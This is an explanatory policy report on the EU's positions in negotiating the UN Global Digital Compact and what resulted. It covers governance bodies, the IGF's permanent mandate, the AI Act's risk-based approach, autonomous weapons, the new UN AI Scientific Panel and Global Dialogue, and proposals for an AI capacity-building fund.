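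In a speech of 14 June 2023, published by the EEAS, the EU put "shared and multi-stakeholder governance" first among the principles it proposed for this part of the Compact. In paragraph 17, states partly adopt this principle by committing to develop and maintain open software, data, AI models and standards through multistakeholder cooperation. They also promise to promote interoperability and increase funding, as the EU had requested. The paragraph omits the EU's warning against concentrated control, although the Compact addresses concentrations of market power elsewhere.

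The same paragraphs cover *digital public infrastructure*, shared systems such as those for digital identity or payments. In June 2023 the EU suggested that countries might choose between open-source software and software that merely follows open standards. The Compact is similarly flexible, recognising in paragraph 15 that each society will develop such systems to suit its own priorities and needs.

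### New UN bodies

The EU defended existing institutions more pointedly after Guterres proposed the Digital Cooperation Forum in May 2023. The FOC Advisory Network feared that the forum would replace the IGF and shift power to states. The proposal for "tripartite" engagement listed governments, companies and civil society, but did not list the technical community separately. The EU was more diplomatic than the network. On 5 June its ambassador suggested that strengthening the IGF, the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, "could help avoid duplication", according to the EEAS.

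By April 2024 the EU had made this a rule. The zero draft contained several new entities and processes, and in a speech in Geneva, *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (2024), the EU declined to support any that "duplicate or erode existing ones". It wanted the IGF, the yearly WSIS Forum and the CSTD to follow up on the Compact. On 1 July its ambassador went further. The EEAS reported that he told the delegations the EU "would not be able to support the creation of centralized multilateral structures" that marginalise other stakeholders.

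Others shared the first half of this position. According to Digital Watch, the G77, the United States, India and Russia also wanted to build on existing bodies or avoid duplication at the February 2024 consultations. Bangladesh supported the Digital Cooperation Forum, while the United States opposed it. The adopted Compact does not create the forum, an outcome for which the EU can claim only part of the credit.

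The Compact did lead to some new bodies, including two on AI and a working group on data governance. It also changed the UN technology envoy's office. In the introduction to its submission, the European Union said it wanted the envoy to improve coordination across the UN, advocate in public debate, uphold the multistakeholder model and bring human rights into all the UN's digital work. It valued the envoy's neutrality and direct line to the Secretary-General.

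In paragraph 72, states asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would take over the envoy's staff and activities and "facilitate system-wide coordination". The result was the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The EU got the coordination it had requested, but paragraph 72 does not task the office with protecting multistakeholder governance or human rights.

The new office mostly passes the EU's test on duplication because it took over an existing office, but some overlap remains. In its 2025 outcome document, the UN General Assembly described the United Nations Group on the Information Society as the UN's mechanism for "policy coherence and programme coordination on digital matters", which is close to the new office's job. The Assembly asked the group for a joint road map to keep work on WSIS and work on the Compact from duplicating each other.

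Under paragraph 74, the General Assembly will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General will supply a progress report, and the IGF, the CSTD and the UN agencies responsible for WSIS will contribute. This is close to the role the EU wanted for these bodies, though governments will lead the review.

### What the 2025 review settled

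The IGF's future depended on WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the summit. In 2015 the General Assembly had renewed the forum's mandate for ten years, so it was due to expire in 2025. On 17 December 2025 the Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a continuing secretariat and "appropriate staffing and resources". The EU had supported this.

Making the forum permanent did not fully solve its funding problem. The Assembly invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for it. According to Digital Watch, UN officials estimated at the adoption meeting that the department hosting the forum's secretariat would need about $1.27 million, including money for six posts, and warned that the funding depended on the UN having enough cash.

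Negotiators also argued again about the role of governments, this time within the IGF. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, some wanted a separate segment for governments, while others feared that it would change the forum's character. The compromise calls on the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Depending on how the IGF organises it, this could become a meeting of states that others mostly watch, or something closer to the forum's existing discussions. The outcome document also repeats the Compact's sentence on enhanced cooperation, which leaves that dispute open until at least the next WSIS review in 2035.

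The Assembly adopted the document by consensus, but the United States, which had defended the multistakeholder model alongside the EU in early 2024, had "serious reservations". Its representative objected to international organisations setting a standard that legitimises international governance of the internet, and opposed the document's references to the Compact.

The European Commission welcomed the WSIS+20 outcome as a forward-looking framework for the next decade, according to CADE's *EU welcomes adoption of WSIS+20 document*. In its 2023 paper, the EU had asked for a more "sustainable" IGF, and the forum's new permanent mandate did more towards that than the Compact's praise.

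## What did the EU ask for on artificial intelligence, and what did it get?

The EU asked for the Compact to reflect its own approach to regulating AI. UN members adopted much of that approach's vocabulary but little of its regulatory content. They also committed to creating two new UN bodies on AI, which the EU had not proposed in 2023 and at first treated with some caution.

### What the EU proposed

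In the sixth chapter of the submission, "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence", the European Union named human oversight, transparency and risk management as its core principles for regulating technology businesses. It argued that trust is crucial for people to accept AI. It warned that algorithms can amplify biases their programmers don't know about, and it wanted more women to help develop AI.

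Most of the chapter's "commitments" describe the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The Act takes a *risk-based approach*, in which legal duties grow with the risk that a use of AI poses. The draft had four tiers:

| Tier | Example | What the draft required |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | General social scoring by public authorities | A ban |
| High risk | Software that screens job applications | High-quality data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
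| Transparency duties | Chatbots and deepfakes | People should know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Low risk | Spam filters | Nothing binding, but the EU encouraged codes of conduct |

(The submission has no examples for the high-risk and low-risk tiers. Job screening comes from the draft law, and the Commission used spam filters as an example when it presented the draft.)

The EU did not clearly ask the UN to copy these tiers. It wrote that it "expects this approach to be reflected" in the Compact, but that sentence comes two paragraphs after the tiers. "This approach" seems to mean a "human-centric and balanced" one that covers a technology's whole life cycle, which few governments would oppose. The EU's ambassador to the UN was more specific in February 2024. According to the EEAS, he wanted the Compact to advocate a risk-based and human rights-based approach, "as exemplified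 by the new EU AI Act", and wanted the UN to promote harmonised approaches to regulating AI and data.

The chapter doesn't mention general-purpose or frontier models, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT about four months earlier. It mentions chatbots only as systems that should make clear they are machines. This follows from the 2021 draft, which sorted AI mainly by what people use it for. A general-purpose model is hard to classify this way because people can use it to write poems or screen job applicants.

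The EU pointed to work on AI under way elsewhere rather than proposing a new UN body. UNESCO's members had adopted a voluntary Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating a convention on AI. The EU signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

The EU has since changed its own plans. It adopted the AI Act in 2024 with added rules for general-purpose models. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The submission also promoted a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because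 it saw no prospect of agreement.

### What the Compact includes

In April 2024 the European Union asked for a "balanced, technology-neutral, and risk-based" approach to governing AI. The Compact's AI section (paragraphs 50 to 63) opens with the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach", which has "inclusive" where the EU had "technology-neutral". In paragraph 55(d), states promise to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". The section also cites the UNESCO Recommendation as a framework to take into account, but doesn't mention the Council of Europe's convention.

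These words have less practical effect in the Compact than in EU law. Under the AI Act, a company can look up which risk tier its product falls into and what it must do as a result. The Compact has no list of prohibited uses, no high-risk category and no binding duties for developers, so almost any government could describe its AI policy as risk-based. A government that scored its citizens' behaviour would break no specific commitment in the AI section, though critics could cite the general commitments on human rights.

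A worldwide ban was unlikely because governments that use such systems would have had to agree to it. States could more easily agree on technical standards. In paragraph 58 of the Compact, they call on standards organisations to develop compatible AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Companies often follow such standards voluntarily to sell abroad, so this paragraph may affect products more than the general principles do.

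The Compact's AI section devotes far more space to capacity-building for developing countries than to regulation. States promise to support training, access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. The EU submission's AI chapter has almost nothing on capacity-building. It describes AI as a tool for meeting climate and development goals, but the EU's offer to cooperate with partners on AI and computing is in the first chapter, on internet access.

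The different emphasis reflects what many UN members lack. According to the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), 59 per cent of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries. Governments without reliable electricity, data or trained staff have more urgent needs than deciding which AI systems are high-risk.

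The EU later gave capacity-building more weight. In the *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), delivered on 14 May, the EU delegate called it "a cornerstone of effective AI governance". She also raised the problem of language. Systems trained mostly on a few languages give less accurate and more expensive results in others, which affects speakers of smaller European languages as well as people in poorer countries.

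### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems can select and attack targets without further human action. In its submission, the European Union insisted that humans must make the decisions about lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. It expected the Compact to reflect this, but paragraph 4 limits the Compact to the non-military domain.

The main text of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* does deal with these weapons. In Action 27(b), states decide to advance discussions "with urgency" in an existing group of government experts. The group should aim "to develop an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be a treaty or something weaker. States also recognise that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to these weapons. Under Action 27(d), they will continue to assess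 the risks and possible opportunities of military AI.

The omission from the Compact matters less than it first seems, because the Compact is an annex to the Pact. According to the EEAS, the EU insisted in December 2023 that neither text should rank above the other and that they should avoid duplication.

But the Pact lacks the most important part of the EU's request. Action 27 doesn't require a human to decide whether to use lethal force, or to control the weapon. Its sentence on humanitarian law restates existing law. The experts also work by consensus, so one country can hold up an agreement. The separate *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* also acknowledges an "urgent need" to address concerns about autonomous weapons and describes the same experts' work as valuable.

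### From doubts to two new bodies

On 17 April 2024 the European Union responded to the zero draft by asking what its AI objectives would add, whether they were feasible and what they would cost the UN. It wanted the UN to build on existing international work, in line with its general objection to new bodies that duplicate old ones. But it was already "open to discuss options" for a scientific panel.

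By 1 July the EU had warmed slightly to the panel and, according to the EEAS, looked forward to discussing the proposal in more detail. It was much less receptive to a proposed AI fund for developing countries. The ambassador said the EU still did not understand the fund's added value and feared it would "divert already scarce financial resources from existing instruments".

The adopted text largely follows this division. In paragraph 56, states commit to setting up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which will meet alongside existing UN conferences, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In paragraph 63, they ask the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building, taking into account his AI advisory body's recommendation for a fund, but they do not create one. The EU had reason to be content with both paragraphs, although other governments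 may have shared its doubts about the funding.

Negotiating the details took almost another year. Spain, an EU member, led the negotiations with Costa Rica and so had a direct part in shaping the new bodies. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The EU joined the consensus but was "not entirely satisfied" with the result.

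Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation. The Panel synthesises existing research in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter thematic briefs.

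The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part. Its co-chairs write a summary, but participants don't negotiate binding rules. Both bodies rely on existing UN staff and money, plus voluntary contributions, which fits the EU's wish to avoid an expensive new institution. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session.

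One provision fits less well with the EU's preference for multistakeholder governance. In 2027 the second Dialogue's co-chairs will lead consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, while other stakeholders can only contribute views.

The new bodies also exclude military AI, as the Compact does. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that a draft of 24 June 2025 made this exclusion explicit. The final resolution applies it to the work of both bodies. The EU still cited international humanitarian law among the foundations for AI governance in its May 2026 statement, but a forum confined to civilian AI can do little to apply that law.

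### The argument over an AI fund

In July 2025, the Secretary-General answered the request in paragraph 63 with a report proposing a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly from governments and philanthropies. The fund would first help countries in the lowest of five tiers of AI development, which have unreliable connections, little computing power and few people with the necessary training. Over two to four years, it would help a group of them reach the next tier, with basic computing facilities and early uses of AI in fields such as health and farming.

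Technology companies could also donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. The report compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Its other suggestions include issuing bonds to make money promised by donors available sooner, and cancelling debts in return for spending on AI.

The report's main argument for public money is that private investors have little reason to go to the poorest countries, where the expected returns don't justify the risk. But it also partly supports the EU's objection. Development banks already use several of the proposed tools, including grants and joint financing, and the report acknowledges that climate finance has suffered from being split among many funds. It therefore also suggests a platform to coordinate donors, which would hold no money of its own.

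The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, wants the EU to lead on the fund and pay into it. In ECFR's *In the web*, written after the Compact's adoption, it argues that the EU has a stake in the matter, because further fragmentation of technology governance would reduce its regulatory power and capacity to innovate. The money could come from the digital part of Global Gateway, which ECFR says has so far paid only for connectivity. The EU could also give entrepreneurs from partner countries access to its supercomputers. (ECFR describes the fund as a recommendation of the Compact, but paragraph 63 only asks for financing options.)

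Cortez (2024), in *Does the US election result mean farewell to the UN's AI governance*, argued that the incoming Trump administration would probably disengage from multilateral institutions, and that the EU should therefore support a coalition to preserve the UN's plans for AI capacity-building.

ECFR's plan takes money from an existing instrument, which the EU had warned against. The disagreement is over whether that money would do more good if spent on computing power and training than on internet cables. For the poorest countries, the EU's caution seems reasonable, because the Secretary-General's report treats stable connectivity as part of the minimum they need. The case for ECFR's plan is stronger where people are already online but can't afford the computing power to adapt AI to local needs.

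### The EU and the new bodies

By September 2025 the EU was describing the Panel and the Dialogue as achievements. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, delivered the EU's statement, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), in New York. She called the UN "an appropriate forum" for addressing the global impact of new technologies, offered the EU's experience with the AI Act and asked for a multidisciplinary Panel, with experts on law, ethics, culture and economics alongside AI specialists.

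The General Assembly voted "overwhelmingly" for the 40 proposed members over strong objections from the United States, AP reported. The EU did not openly dispute the appointments. The members' term began on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as a United Nations transcript shows.

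The EU's main concern since then has been the Panel's independence. At a meeting with the co-chairs on 19 June 2026, its delegate asked how they manage conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. According to the EEAS, she wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's deliberations. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't bar people who have them. A stricter rule would have excluded many of the people who know most about advanced AI, since companies do much of the work in that field.

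The EU also worried that AI develops too quickly for a yearly report. It suggested briefs on nine subjects, including the labour market, children, cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors. The Panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July (Onmanorama, 2026). In November it released a brief on AI capacity-building, a subject closer to the Compact's priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises that brief, in which the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

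In April 2026 the EU complained that plenary sessions would take up over a day of the two-day Dialogue, and asked for a follow-up mechanism to track whether countries implement agreed principles, the EEAS reported. In its May statement the EU went further than it had in 2023, calling for "a baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails", based particularly on human rights law, and for shared methods of auditing high-risk AI. Its delegate argued that trust could not rest on companies' assessments of themselves. She also asked for attention to agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, because existing rules don't yet deal adequately with who controls them and who is accountable.

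The EU's demand for audits was somewhat awkward because the postponement of its own rules for high-risk AI took effect about ten weeks later. The EU could answer that it had only delayed those rules, but other governments could fairly ask why they should move faster than Europe.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It gave a prominent place to frontier AI, which the 2023 submission had not mentioned. Viola said frontier AI's capabilities had been "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago", and that recent developments showed that countries needed to share information quickly and prepare together. He wanted the Panel to work "free of any external pressure or influence" and supply the evidence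 for policy.

Viola emphasised investment at least as much as regulation. He promoted an "AI-first approach" and new computing centres, and said that EU law intervenes only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable". This understates the AI Act's reach, since its transparency duties also cover ordinary chatbots.

In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a further UN text on AI, a draft resolution on its governance, after objections from the EU and the United States. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The text would endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI. The EU had accepted such a role when it welcomed the Dialogue, so it probably objected to how the draft defined that role, or to overlap with the bodies the Assembly had just created.
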